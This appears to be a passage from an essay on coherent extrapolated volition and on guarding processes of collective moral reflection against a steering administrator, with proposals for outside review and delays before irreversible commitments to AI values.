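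Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers still have other choices to make. They define the wishes that the AI starts from, and different definitions might lead to different final procedures, each of which approves of itself. They also decide whose wishes count at the start, and whether the AI combines everyone's wishes or serves each person separately. Yudkowsky prefers to combine them because people could later switch from combined to separate wishes, but not the reverse. He concedes that 80% of humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refuses to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because it would impose the programmers' morality on everyone.

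The proposal also depends on being able to build such AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as something to attempt only when one is extremely confident that the AI can be aligned on complicated targets.

### When the judges are products of the process

Hurwicz's voters can stop the regress because a corrupt official doesn't usually change what voters mean by corruption, but an administrator of moral reflection might change what participants mean by it. After five years of hearing that disagreement is a sign of immaturity, participants could sincerely see expelling dissenters as good management.

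Participants could guard against this by writing down, before they enter, what would make them distrust the administrator. They might list pressure to cut off friends or a growing reluctance to hear critics. Outsiders would keep the lists and compare them with what happened. This works for warning signs people can foresee, but a subtle slant in the briefings probably wouldn't be on anyone's list.

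People who have never entered the environment could also review its conclusions. They are free of the administrator's influence, but they lack whatever participants have learned, and may react like Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800. Reviewers from a parallel environment would be better, because they have spent as long on the question under a different administrator. If participants can explain a surprising conclusion to these reviewers and convince many of them, steering is a less likely explanation, though the reviewers would miss a bias that both environments share.

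A conclusion that can't be undone creates a separate problem. Elections, audits and dismissals mostly work by catching misconduct and punishing it later. If a group's conclusion immediately and permanently fixes the values of powerful AI systems, catching the administrator a year later changes nothing. Suppose that each year investigators discover 30% of the captured environments not yet found. This doesn't help against a commitment that takes effect at once, but if the commitment were delayed five years, they would find about 83% of the captured environments first. Waiting is also risky if less careful people can act in the meantime.

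The early conclusions reached in a protected environment could apply only to decisions that people can later reverse, with a delay and an outside review required before any permanent commitment. The administrator should not decide which commitments count as permanent, because an administrator who wanted to avoid the review would have an incentive to label a permanent commitment temporary.
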